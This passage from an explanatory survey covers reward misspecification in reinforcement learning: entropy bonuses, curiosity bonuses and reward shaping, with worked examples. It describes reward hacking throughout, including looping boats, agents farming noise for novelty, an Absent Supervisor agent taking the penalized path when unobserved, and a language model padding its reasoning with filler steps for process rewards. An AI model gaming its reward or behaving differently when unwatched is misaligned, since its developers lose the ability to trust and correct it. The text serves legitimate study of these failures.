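Many reward hacks break both limits, because the proxy greatly overestimates the reward for one behavior and is about right on the rest. Suppose the first action is a hack that is really worth 0. Its reward then falls by 2, almost three times the limit of log 2 ≈ 0.69, and no other reward rises to compensate. The regularized policy now averages 0.27 instead of the guaranteed 1.62. This is still better than always choosing the hack, which earns 0, but worse than always choosing the second action, which earns 1.

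A larger α widens the set but also penalizes predictable behavior more heavily. To cover the hidden 30-point penalty in Absent Supervisor, which has four actions, α must be at least 30/log 4 ≈ 21.6. At that strength, the agent gives up 30 points in the regularized objective for each fully predictable move. Walking the three-step direct path therefore gives up 90 points to gain 47, so the agent would score better by moving almost at random.

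The result for the Boat Race is little better. Its true score belongs to the set only if α is at least about 1.44. At that value, the boat's proxy reward is already slightly negative, and its true score averages 0.26 per move. The theorem guarantees only −0.36 per move, which is worse than the 0 earned by looping.

The two papers differ on whether the method is robust to the reward it trains on. Eysenbach and Levine say it is not. Brekelmans and colleagues trace this to measuring entropy directly instead of measuring the distance from uniform choice. Both measures lead to the same best policy, but they differ by a constant that changes which rewards the guarantee covers. With the distance measure, the guarantee always covers the training reward, and a stronger bonus always enlarges the set of rewards covered.

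Experiments support the theorems for the kinds of error they cover. Eysenbach and Levine trained agents on four simulated control tasks and then scored them on the worst reward in the set. Standard training and entropy-regularized training both did well on the original reward, but only the regularized agents did well on the worst one. When the environment changed instead, such as when an object was pushed off course partway through a task, only relatively large entropy coefficients gave much protection.

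*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) comes closer to the situation of a developer with a faulty proxy. It trained agents on deliberately altered rewards for two simulated tasks, a swinging pendulum and the HalfCheetah robot, and tested them on the true rewards. Some entropy did better than none on both tasks, and too much did worse. The entropy bonus did help with a wrong reward, but only testing on the true reward could show how much entropy to use.

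### Entropy with a safety constraint

An entropy bonus can make a policy safer if something else marks what is dangerous. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) studies agents that must avoid certain failure states. One environment is a grid with a cliff along the middle of the bottom row and a target column on the right. The agent loses 1 point per move until it reaches the cliff or the target.

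In the first setup, a fence surrounds the cliff, so an agent next to it has three available moves instead of four. The maximum entropy there is log 3 ≈ 1.10 instead of log 4 ≈ 1.39. A policy that earns an entropy bonus therefore tends to avoid cells beside the cliff and, to a lesser degree, the cells that lead to them. As the bonus's weight α rises, the agent's most likely path moves further from the edge and takes longer to reach the target.

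The fence marks where the danger is for the agent. Without a fence or a penalty, falling off the cliff stops the loss of points just as reaching the target does, and all four actions remain available afterwards, so neither the reward nor the entropy bonus gives the agent a reason to prefer the target to the cliff.

A fence is rarely practical outside a grid, but Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty for failure can replace it. Above some finite penalty, a policy that always takes the regularized policy's most likely action is safe. But entropy counteracts the penalty, since a random policy will sometimes step off the cliff. For any fixed penalty, a high enough α makes the agent unsafe again, so a developer who raises the bonus has to raise the penalty too.

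They also tested this on two standard simulated robots, training without disturbances and then adding random noise to the actions. One task rewarded a pendulum for leaning toward 40 degrees, which its motor was too weak to hold, and penalized it for falling past 90. With a higher α, the pendulum stayed closer to upright and survived much stronger noise, but it earned less reward. The other robot was a one-legged hopper with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy states such as a fall. It also became more robust as α rose, but its gait slowed. At higher settings, some training runs produced a hopper that stood still and collected the reward for staying healthy.

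## Curiosity and novelty bonuses

A curiosity bonus rewards the boat for reaching unfamiliar states, so it depends on where the boat goes, whereas an entropy bonus depends only on how randomly the boat chooses its moves. The lap and the loop visit different cells, so a curiosity bonus can favor one of them even though the proxy reward can't.

With the bonus, the training reward at step t becomes

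r_t = e_t + β·i_t,

where e_t is the task reward, i_t is the bonus and β sets its weight. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) uses this form for a range of methods, which differ in how they compute i_t.

### Counting visits

The simplest method keeps a count N(s) of the visits to each state s and pays

i = 1/√N(s).

The first visit to a place earns a bonus of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1, so an agent has a reason to try somewhere new even if it has never received any task reward. For small environments, theorists have proved limits on how far an agent with this kind of bonus can fall short of the best policy. But "best" means best on the reward the agent receives, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors in that reward.

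In a video game, hardly any screen appears twice, and exact counts are nearly useless. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with *pseudo-counts*. Their program trains a model that gives each screen a probability. It notes the current screen's probability ρ, lets the model learn from that screen once more, and notes the new probability ρ′. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ sightings of this screen among n̂ screens, then ρ would be N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would be (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving these two equations gives

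N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

If the probability rises from 0.25 to 0.4, for example, the pseudo-count is 0.25 × 0.6/0.15 = 1, as if the screen had appeared once in four observations. A screen that resembles many earlier ones barely changes the model, so it gets a high pseudo-count and a small bonus.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must get past traps and can go hundreds of steps between rewards. Most published agents had average scores close to zero. Within 50 million frames, an agent with the bonus learned to consistently get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

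### Rewarding prediction errors

Another kind of bonus pays the agent when it fails to predict what happens next. In the version studied by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, a network φ turns each observation x into a list of numbers. A second network, f, takes the current observation and action and predicts the list for the next observation. The bonus is the squared error:

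i_t = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖².

The second network keeps training on whatever the agent sees, so the bonus for familiar events shrinks.

Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments on this bonus alone, with no task reward. They also removed the end-of-game signal, because it can reveal what the game rewards. Depending on the choice of φ, the agents scored higher than random play in 70 or 75 percent of the Atari games. In Breakout, hitting bricks produces increasingly unfamiliar patterns and running out of lives brings back the familiar full wall, so a curious agent learns to keep the ball in play.

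Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to place new sights along the route to success. A curiosity-driven agent sometimes did worse than random play when novelty was unrelated to score or when it explored poorly. A curiosity bonus can therefore make an agent seem to understand a game's objective when the designer has simply made novelty coincide with progress toward it.

The bonus helped most clearly in a maze of nine rooms, where the only reward was 1 point for reaching a goal in the farthest room. No agent found the goal without the bonus, while agents with it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The reward was correct, and the agents only needed to find it.

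A prediction can also be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with novelty. The event may be truly random, the agent may lack information it needs, or the network may be too simple or badly trained. *Random network distillation* avoids some of these problems by changing what the network has to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, describe the method:

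1. Create a network g with random weights and never train it.
2. Train a second network, ĝ, to reproduce g's output on the observations the agent has seen.
3. Pay the bonus i = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖² for each new observation x.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" describes a bonus based on the error a network ĝ makes when predicting the output of g, a fixed network with random weights. The output of g is meaningless, but it is always the same for the same observation, so ĝ can learn it. The error is small for observations like those ĝ was trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. The paper compares the same learning algorithm with and without a bonus on six games with rare rewards.

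| Game | No bonus | Bonus for predicting the next observation badly | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

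The bonus greatly improved results in the first three games but did little in the others. People score far higher in Solaris and Pitfall!, so by Ng's test the agents playing those two games still had an optimization failure.

Montezuma's Revenge also has a puzzle that the agent rarely solved, even with the bonus. The first level has six locked doors but only four keys, and its last room is behind two of those doors. Opening an easier door earns points immediately but uses up a key, so the player has to give up some of those points to finish the level. The bonus the agent received for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points.

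### The Boat Race with a count bonus

Suppose the boat gets the bonus 1/√N for each cell it enters, with the counts starting from zero in every run of 50 moves. A boat sailing laps enters six of the eight cells 6 times each and the other two 7 times each. Six visits to a cell earn 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√6 ≈ 3.64, and seven earn about 4.02, so the total is about 29.9. The boat that loops between two cells enters each 25 times and earns about 8.64 from each, or 17.3 in total. Both boats earn 25 on the proxy, so sailing laps now scores higher for any positive β.

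This is a better result than an entropy bonus could produce, since that bonus at best left the boat going forward from half of its arrow tiles. But the count bonus depends only on how evenly the boat covers the cells, and the boat can cover them evenly without racing. For example, it could step on and off the first arrow five times before moving on to the next corner, do the same at the second and third arrows, and step on and off the fourth arrow six times before returning to the start.

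| Behavior over 50 moves | Proxy reward | Count bonus | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps | 25 | 29.9 | 50 |
| Two-cell loop | 25 | 17.3 | 0 |
| One slow lap, stepping on and off every arrow | 25 | 29.9 | 8 |

The slow boat also enters six cells 6 times and two cells 7 times, so it earns the same bonus as the racing boat. The bonus broke one tie but leaves these two boats tied. Discounting later rewards would favor the racing boat, because it reaches the new cells sooner.

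The bonus favors the lap over the loop only because the lap happens to cover more cells. The other hypothetical designers described earlier wanted the boat to stay within one cell of its starting corner, and the same bonus would give their boat an extra 12.6β per run for leaving that area.

In Absent Supervisor, the intended detour also enters more new cells than the direct path, nine compared with three, but the direct path earns 6 more points on the proxy when the supervisor is away. The bonus therefore makes the detour score higher only if β is above 1. Each step loses 1 point, so at that weight the bonus for entering a new cell exceeds the step penalty. The agent then gains by exploring the room before it goes to the goal, and the punishment tile counts as a new cell like any other.

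Developers often keep the counts throughout training instead of resetting them after each run. After 1,000 runs of laps, the boat has entered each cell about 6,250 times, so another run earns a total bonus of only about 0.6, whether the boat sails laps or loops. If the boat then starts to loop, the neglected cells slowly become worth more. But it can even out the counts without racing by looping on different arrows in different runs. If it uses the four arrows equally often, its true score averages about 3 out of 50.

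### A screen full of noise

An agent can also exploit a bonus for prediction error by watching a screen of random static. It can never predict the next image, so the bonus never runs out. Burda and colleagues tested this by adding a television to their maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training. The bonus is a proxy for learning something new, but an agent watching the television collects it without learning anything. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes this behavior as a reward-hacking policy.

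Agents can find the same loophole in a game with no television. The version of Montezuma's Revenge used in the tests sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random. An agent with the next-observation bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether its next step would take it into the other room. It scored 400 on average, compared with 2,497 for the agent with no bonus.

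A novelty bonus that doesn't rely on prediction can fail in a similar way. Dharna and colleagues describe how the developer Whidden rewarded an agent playing Pokémon Red for each screen that didn't closely match an earlier one. The agent soon left its starting room but stayed in one part of the first town, where moving water, flowers and passersby kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. The repair was easy because Whidden could see that watching the scenery wasn't the goal of the game.

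Random network distillation is less vulnerable to noise, but this depends on the network's input. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested several bonuses in a grid of 900 cells, where 450 cells each showed a fixed picture and others showed new random pixels at every visit. The agent had to learn to predict the fixed pictures. When the random network received the agent's position, the final prediction error was 2.22. When it received the picture, the error was 6.84, hardly better than the 7.07 from guessing one half for every random pixel. Each set of random pixels is a new picture, so the second version kept rewarding the agent for looking at noise.

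Even without noise, the agents that Burda and colleagues trained with random network distillation often kept putting themselves in danger after collecting all the game rewards they could reliably get. For example, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suggest that the agents did this because dangerous moments are hard to reach and therefore stay rare in their experience. The researchers also foresaw that if task rewards carried over from one game to the next, an agent might collect an early reward, die on purpose and collect it again, so they let only the curiosity bonus carry over.

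*Information gain* is a more principled bonus. The agent keeps beliefs about how its environment works, and the bonus is how much each observation reduces its uncertainty. Static earns no bonus once the agent recognizes it as static. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that bonuses of this kind shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain about its environment and rewards. They recommend this property because a bonus that never fades may pull the final policy away from the best one for the task.

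A developer should want the bonus to fade if the task reward is correct. But if the reward is faulty, the agent learns its environment thoroughly and still maximizes the same faulty reward. In Absent Supervisor, it would return to the direct path. A bonus that persists can change the final policy, but it pushes the policy toward novelty, which may not be what people wanted.

### An alarm and a display

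A curiosity bonus can also be a poor guide to exploration itself. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this with an imaginary machine. It has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay or never ring at all, and an agent must choose one of two permanent modes when the machine starts:

- Inspection tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring, and then leaves the machine's display off.
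- Play keeps the display on. It shows random digits and colors in response to button presses, by a rule that the agent already knows.

Inspection is the better way to learn about the machine. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode, but an agent that inspected also knows the rule, so it can produce realistic display outputs for itself. An agent that chose play can't work out the answer it skipped, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later or might never ring.

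Viteri and colleagues then worked out which mode the best policy chooses under several standard bonuses. With a pseudo-count bonus over 64 steps or more, every optimal policy skips inspection, because the active display shows varied symbols while the inspecting agent sees almost only zeros. A bonus for surprising observations gives the same result at any discount rate, because the display's random outputs never stop being surprising. *Empowerment*, which rewards the ability to influence future observations, also favors play, because the buttons change the display only in that mode.

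Information gain favors inspection over listening whenever the number of steps is finite or later rewards are discounted. With no time limit and no discount, the two tie, because an agent that keeps listening will eventually hear any alarm that rings.

Another bonus in the paper rewards the agent for how far its beliefs move, measured by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the possible worlds. Suppose four hidden bits make sixteen worlds equally likely. If the agent learns all four bits at once, the probability of the true world rises by 15/16 and the probabilities of the others fall by a total of 15/16, so the bonus is 1.875. If it learns only three of the bits, one at a time, it gets a larger bonus of 3, because each bit moves its beliefs by 1.

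These are proofs about optimal policies in small, specially built environments, and a trained agent might never reach such a policy. Viteri and colleagues also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds, and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability, total information gain always ranks a strictly more informative policy higher. But a perfect explorer in the Boat Race would learn only how the boat moves and what visible reward it receives, and would still rank the lap and the loop equally.

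### Looking for bugs on purpose

Exploration could make a faulty reward more harmful, since an agent that seeks out rare situations may find exploits that an ordinary agent would miss. Game companies use this tendency deliberately in playtesting. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) trained 320 agents at Electronic Arts to explore a map 500 meters on each side. The agents' only task was to visit places that other agents had rarely visited. Reaching a spot more than 5 meters from any earlier one earned a reward of about 0.5, which fell steadily to zero over 500 visits.

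The agents covered about 90 percent of the map in 24 hours, while a random policy reached only the easily accessible areas. They went through a wall where the testers had deliberately removed part of the collision boundary, and they found all the spots the testers had built to trap players. They also found mistakes nobody had planted, including a wall with a slope that let them climb it without using the elevator and a gap between two objects that trapped them until the physics engine threw them into the air.

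When Burda and colleagues had curious agents control both paddles in Pong, the rallies became so long that they accidentally broke the game's emulator, which stopped responding and cycled through random background colors.

These examples show that novelty-seeking agents find bugs. Gordillo and colleagues compared theirs only with random play, so the results don't show whether such agents find exploits sooner than agents trained on a faulty score. In the Boat Race, Huang and colleagues found that networks trained on the proxy discovered the loop by themselves, so ordinary training is enough to find that exploit.

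A more recent experiment at Electronic Arts does compare ordinary training with a search for variety. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalie of the hockey game NHL 26. In 20 separate runs, they trained a forward from scratch to score. Nine runs ended with the same kind of shot from the left and eleven with the same kind of backhand from the right. The runs converged on these two strategies even though the learning algorithm already included an entropy bonus.

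They then trained a series of agents and gave each one no reward for goals that resembled an earlier agent's. A goal counted as similar if it used the same type of shot from within 2 meters of the earlier one. Two such series found both of the original strategies and eight more. The researchers showed the game's developers the results of their first trial, and six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found. One surprising strategy was to score without shooting.

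The researchers decided in advance which differences between goals mattered, so this method isn't a curiosity bonus. It found more exploits, but it didn't find the first one sooner, because the first agent in each series trained in the ordinary way. A series of ten took about 14 hours. The program still couldn't distinguish an exploit from a good hockey play, so people had to review every strategy it found.

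### Subtracting the bonus

It isn't clear how well any of this carries over to language models. Almost every long answer is new when compared word for word, so a novelty bonus might reward rephrasing, much as a per-token entropy bonus does. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) call earlier work on curiosity rewards for training language models preliminary, with mixed results. They suspect that the curiosity networks in that work did poorly because they learned from scratch instead of building on a trained model's features. The game experiments also can't show whether a novelty bonus would lead a language model to exploits sooner.

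Yu and colleagues use the same measurement for the opposite purpose. They subtract the prediction error from the reward, so that unfamiliar answers score lower. They apply this to best-of-n sampling. For a question x and an answer y, the score used to pick the best answer is

r̂(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

Here r̂ is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. T is the list of numbers that one of the reward model's inner layers computes for the answer. P is a smaller network that learns to predict those numbers from ordinary answers by the same language model. Nobody has to mark those answers as right or wrong.

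The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the true objective was a correct final answer. P trained only on questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers when n was 512. In the last column, the program picked the most predictable answer without using the reward model's score.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model minus prediction error | Prediction error alone |
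|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (other reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3 percent and then fell as the number of samples increased, the same pattern of overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. The penalty prevented most of that fall. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a problem about laundry first among 1,000 answers, and adding the penalty moved it to 996th.

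The last column shows that picking the most predictable answer did almost as well as the full method on GSM8K and better on the other two tests. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from avoiding strange answers rather than from making better use of the reward model's scores.

The choice of T also matters. Yu and colleagues found that the best final accuracy on GSM8K was 71.2 percent with no penalty, 81.0 percent with a penalty that used the reward model's features, and 74.9 percent when they replaced those features with a random network's, as in random network distillation. The random features apparently didn't separate unusual answers from typical ones in a way that mattered for correctness. Larger versions of P predicted T more closely but led to slightly lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger versions also predicting strange answers well.

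This worked well, and it is a generic fix by the definition used here because it uses no new judgments of which answers are correct. Yu and colleagues state that it assumes the reward model is roughly right about typical answers but can be badly wrong about unusual ones. Best-of-n sampling with a large n tends to find those unusual answers, so the penalty applies where the errors are.

The assumption can fail in two ways. If the reward model overrates a mistake that the language model makes very often, P will have been trained on many examples of it, and the penalty will be close to zero. If the language model solves a problem correctly by an uncommon method, the penalty may lower the solution's score below that of a familiar wrong answer.

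## Dense rewards and reward shaping

Unlike a curiosity bonus, a dense reward requires its designer to know something about which steps lead toward the goal. That knowledge could correct a faulty reward, but the safest way to add it leaves the faulty reward's optimal policies unchanged.

### Why distant rewards slow learning

Suppose a task takes ten correct choices in a row, each between two options, and one mistake ends the run with no reward. A policy that chooses at random succeeds about once in 1,024 runs. Until a run succeeds, every run earns 0, so the reward gives the optimizer no basis for favoring one run over another.

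After the first success, the optimizer still has to determine which choices mattered. Many simple algorithms estimate the future reward after each choice and update that estimate using the estimate for the next choice. The first success then raises only the estimate for the tenth choice, the second success raises the estimate for the ninth, and the first choice gets no credit until the tenth success. If every correct choice also earned 1 point, the agent could learn the first choice within a few runs, then the second, and so on. Adding such rewards is called *reward shaping*.

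A careless addition to the reward can make the agent's behavior worse. Klassen's (2016) class slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example with a row of four cells leading to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each move between cells and earns 100 for moving into the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move to the right. Moving right then earns 2 points and moving left still loses 1, so a round trip between two cells earns 1. With no time limit, the agent does best by moving back and forth forever and never reaching the goal.

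### Shaping that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. If γ = 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each cell to the right in Klassen's row, moving right still earns 2, but moving left now loses 4. A round trip therefore loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

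The same cancellation happens in any environment. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of the added terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms remain. The last term disappears if the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever a run ends. It also disappears in an endless run if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, so the shaped reward ranks all policies as the original did.

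Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any added reward that doesn't have this form will change the best policy in some environment.

Shaping can speed up learning without changing the ranking. The ideal potential is the *value* of each state, the expected return from there under the best policy. With that potential, the best action earns an average shaped reward of 0 and every worse action earns less, so the agent can judge an action by the next reward alone. Designers don't know the values, but a rough guess may be enough. In one experiment that Klassen describes, the agent crosses a grid, loses 1 point per step, and moves as intended about 80 percent of the time. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a reasonable estimate of the points it has still to lose, and the potential is minus that estimate.

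Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as adding the potential to the learner's initial value estimates. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess, and a bad guess can slow learning. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current value estimates as the potential, so the designer doesn't have to guess one. It is a generic fix in the sense used here because those estimates come entirely from the reward the agent already receives.

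### A potential on the Boat Race

The proof that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies does not assume that the original reward is right. If a bad policy is optimal under that reward, it remains optimal after shaping. In Absent Supervisor, the direct path earns 47 points and the safe detour earns 41. Any potential changes both totals equally, so the direct path keeps its 6-point lead. A potential based on distance to the goal would probably only help the agent find the direct path sooner, even though it is the wrong one.

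In the Boat Race, a designer might number the eight cells from 0 to 7 clockwise from the start and use those numbers as the potential. Without discounting, a boat sailing a lap gains 1 point on each of its first seven moves and loses 7 on the eighth, when it returns to cell 0. A boat in the two-cell loop gains 1 and then loses 1. Both sums are zero, so the shaping does not break the tie between the lap and the loop. The same would be true of any other numbering, because both boats end up where they began.

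After 100 moves, the lapping boat is on cell 4 and the looping boat is on cell 0, so if the designer forgets to set the final potential to 0, the lapping boat keeps 4 extra points. But a boat that loops for 96 moves and then sails forward for four also keeps 4 extra points, although its true score is 4, compared with 100 for the lapping boat.

A designer could also include the distance sailed in the state and use the net number of clockwise moves as the potential. Each clockwise move would then add 1 and each counterclockwise move would subtract 1, which is the true score. For the theorem to apply, though, the potential must return to 0 at the end, so the final step subtracts the boat's entire net gain from shaping. Omitting that subtraction makes the lap win, but only because the shaping no longer preserves the original ranking.

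Wiewiora's result implies that a potential could still affect which of the tied routes a boat learns first, much as the network's starting weights can, but the reward would not favor staying on that route.

### Shaping that changes the objective

Suppose the designer instead adds 1 point for every clockwise move and nothing for stepping back. The table gives the total training reward over 100 moves, with the potential set to 0 at the start and end.

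| Added reward | Lap | Two-cell loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Potential over positions | 50 | 50 |
| +1 per clockwise move | 150 | 100 |
| +1 per clockwise move, −1 per counterclockwise move | 150 | 50 |

The additions in the third row break the tie correctly. They sum to 8 over a full lap, so no potential over positions could have produced them. They work because the designer knew the boat should keep going clockwise and put that knowledge into the reward.

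Much the same rule failed badly in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. According to a passage that Klassen quotes, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that took it closer to the goal and lost none on the rest.

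Rewarding progress without penalizing backward movement works on the boat's track because the track has no end. The boat can always collect more reward by going forward, so moving backward wastes time. The distance to the bicycle's goal is finite, so the rider can keep collecting reward only by repeatedly moving away from the goal and approaching it again.

The original Boat Race reward has a version of the bicycle's flaw. It gives 3 points for entering an arrow tile clockwise but no extra penalty for backing off it. Since only every other cell has an arrow, the boat can step back from one without missing a reward. If all eight cells gave the reward, the boat would miss one by stepping back.

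### Rewards by trial and error

Most designers don't use potentials. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. It then tested how this practice affects rewards.

Their environment, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values and excluded reward functions that obviously favored drinking forever, which left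 5,196.

The researchers trained ten agents on each reward function with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the functions by how many steps the agents spent without hunger during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the functions again. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between the rankings for two learning rates. In a smaller test with 107 reward functions that people had written, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 across pairs of four algorithms.

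Averages over ten agents are noisy, and noise pulls such correlations toward zero. But the largest differences held up when Booth and colleagues ran 1,000 more trials. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.8, agents trained on it averaged between about 87,000 and 102,000 steps without hunger, out of 400,000, so a designer who tuned the reward at that discount factor would have thought it was good. With a discount factor of 0.99, agents averaged between about 5,000 and 20,000.

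Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, spend an hour on the task. Each participant chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. All of the available algorithms could learn from the true objective alone, but 29 of the 30 participants shaped the reward.

Fifteen of the 22 people in the overfitting analysis had tried and dropped a reward function that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. That is a fairly loose test, since a single better attempt with any of the three algorithms is enough. It is more worrying that 16 of the 30 people submitted a reward function whose best policy failed the task in at least one arrangement of food and water.

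The main cause was that people judged each state separately, although the agent adds up rewards over the whole run. Twenty-five of the 30 reasoned this way, and only about nine mentioned accumulation. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, although each value looks sensible on its own. An agent that keeps drinking collects 0.3 over and over, while one that goes for food risks becoming thirsty on the way and losing 1 point per step.

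### Paying for the means

Water is useful in Hungry Thirsty only because it lets the agent eat. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies the general problem of rewarding a means as if it were an end. It gives a small example in which this leads to the worst possible result, even though people value the means because those states lead to the goal.

The example has three states, and the agent can choose to move or stay:

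- The common state pays 0. Choosing to move takes the agent to the means with a small probability ε, and otherwise it remains where it is.
- The means pays −1. The agent can stay there, or move on to the goal.
- The goal pays a large reward M and always returns the agent to the common state.

Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always chooses to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives 5 points for the means instead of −1.

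| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 5 |

The agent that maximizes the proxy goes to the means and stays there, and no policy has a lower true average. Any reward above about 0.99 for the means is enough to cause this, because the agent can collect that reward on every step but can collect the goal's 100 points only about once in 102 steps.

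Marklund and colleagues measure the error by how much of each state's value, here taken relative to the average reward, is mixed into the true reward. The means has a value about 97 points above the common state, almost as much as the goal's 99, because an agent at the means has almost reached the goal. With these numbers, a proxy that is 98 percent true reward and 2 percent value still leads the agent to the goal, but at about 2.03 percent value the agent stops at the means. They prove that for any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, a large enough M and a small enough ε produce the worst outcome.

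Raising the reward for the means from −1 to 5 is a "slight" change compared with the goal's 100 points, but a large one compared with the 0.97 per step that the best policy earns.

The same values would have been harmless as a potential. An agent that stays at the means gains no potential from one step to the next, so the shaping adds nothing and the agent still loses 1 point per step. The harm comes from adding a state's full value to the reward on every visit instead of only the change in value.

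Rewards that a system learns from people can contain this error without anyone intending it. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes that retells the argument, gives the example of a robot looking for treasure in a grid. A person comparing two short clips in which the robot doesn't reach the treasure will tend to prefer the one where it gets closer. The usual learning method assumes that people compare only the reward within each clip, so it treats getting closer as rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single moves and judge them by the value of where they lead, the learned reward equals that value plus a constant.

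Something like this happened in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues that the paper cites, an agent trained on a learned reward went to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues think the danger is greatest when the agent can rarely revisit high-reward states but can easily revisit the states that lead to them. They haven't proved this beyond the three-state example, and they say their exact definition of the error is probably too strict for real learned rewards.

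### Rewards for single reasoning steps

A language model solving a mathematics problem may write hundreds of lines before a verifier checks the answer. Developers can give it earlier feedback with a *process reward model*, which scores each step of the reasoning, and they may also hope to improve the reasoning itself. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that a reward based only on the final answer is the same whether the model derived the answer or found it by guessing and checking. The paper suggests penalizing bad reasoning during training, but doesn't test this.

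In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried adding step rewards to a reward for correct answers. They are a different group from the one that measured overoptimization. To train the process reward model, they had another language model complete each partial solution eight times, and they labeled the latest step correct if any completion reached the right answer. The score therefore estimates how promising a partial solution is, which is close to a value in the sense above, and they gave it as a reward at every step.

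The trained model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, learned to write more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it produced lines such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97, and later wrote steps of a single word or an emoji. The total reward for this answer was 146.42. A correct answer was worth 5 points, so six filler steps with scores like 0.97 were worth more than solving the problem.

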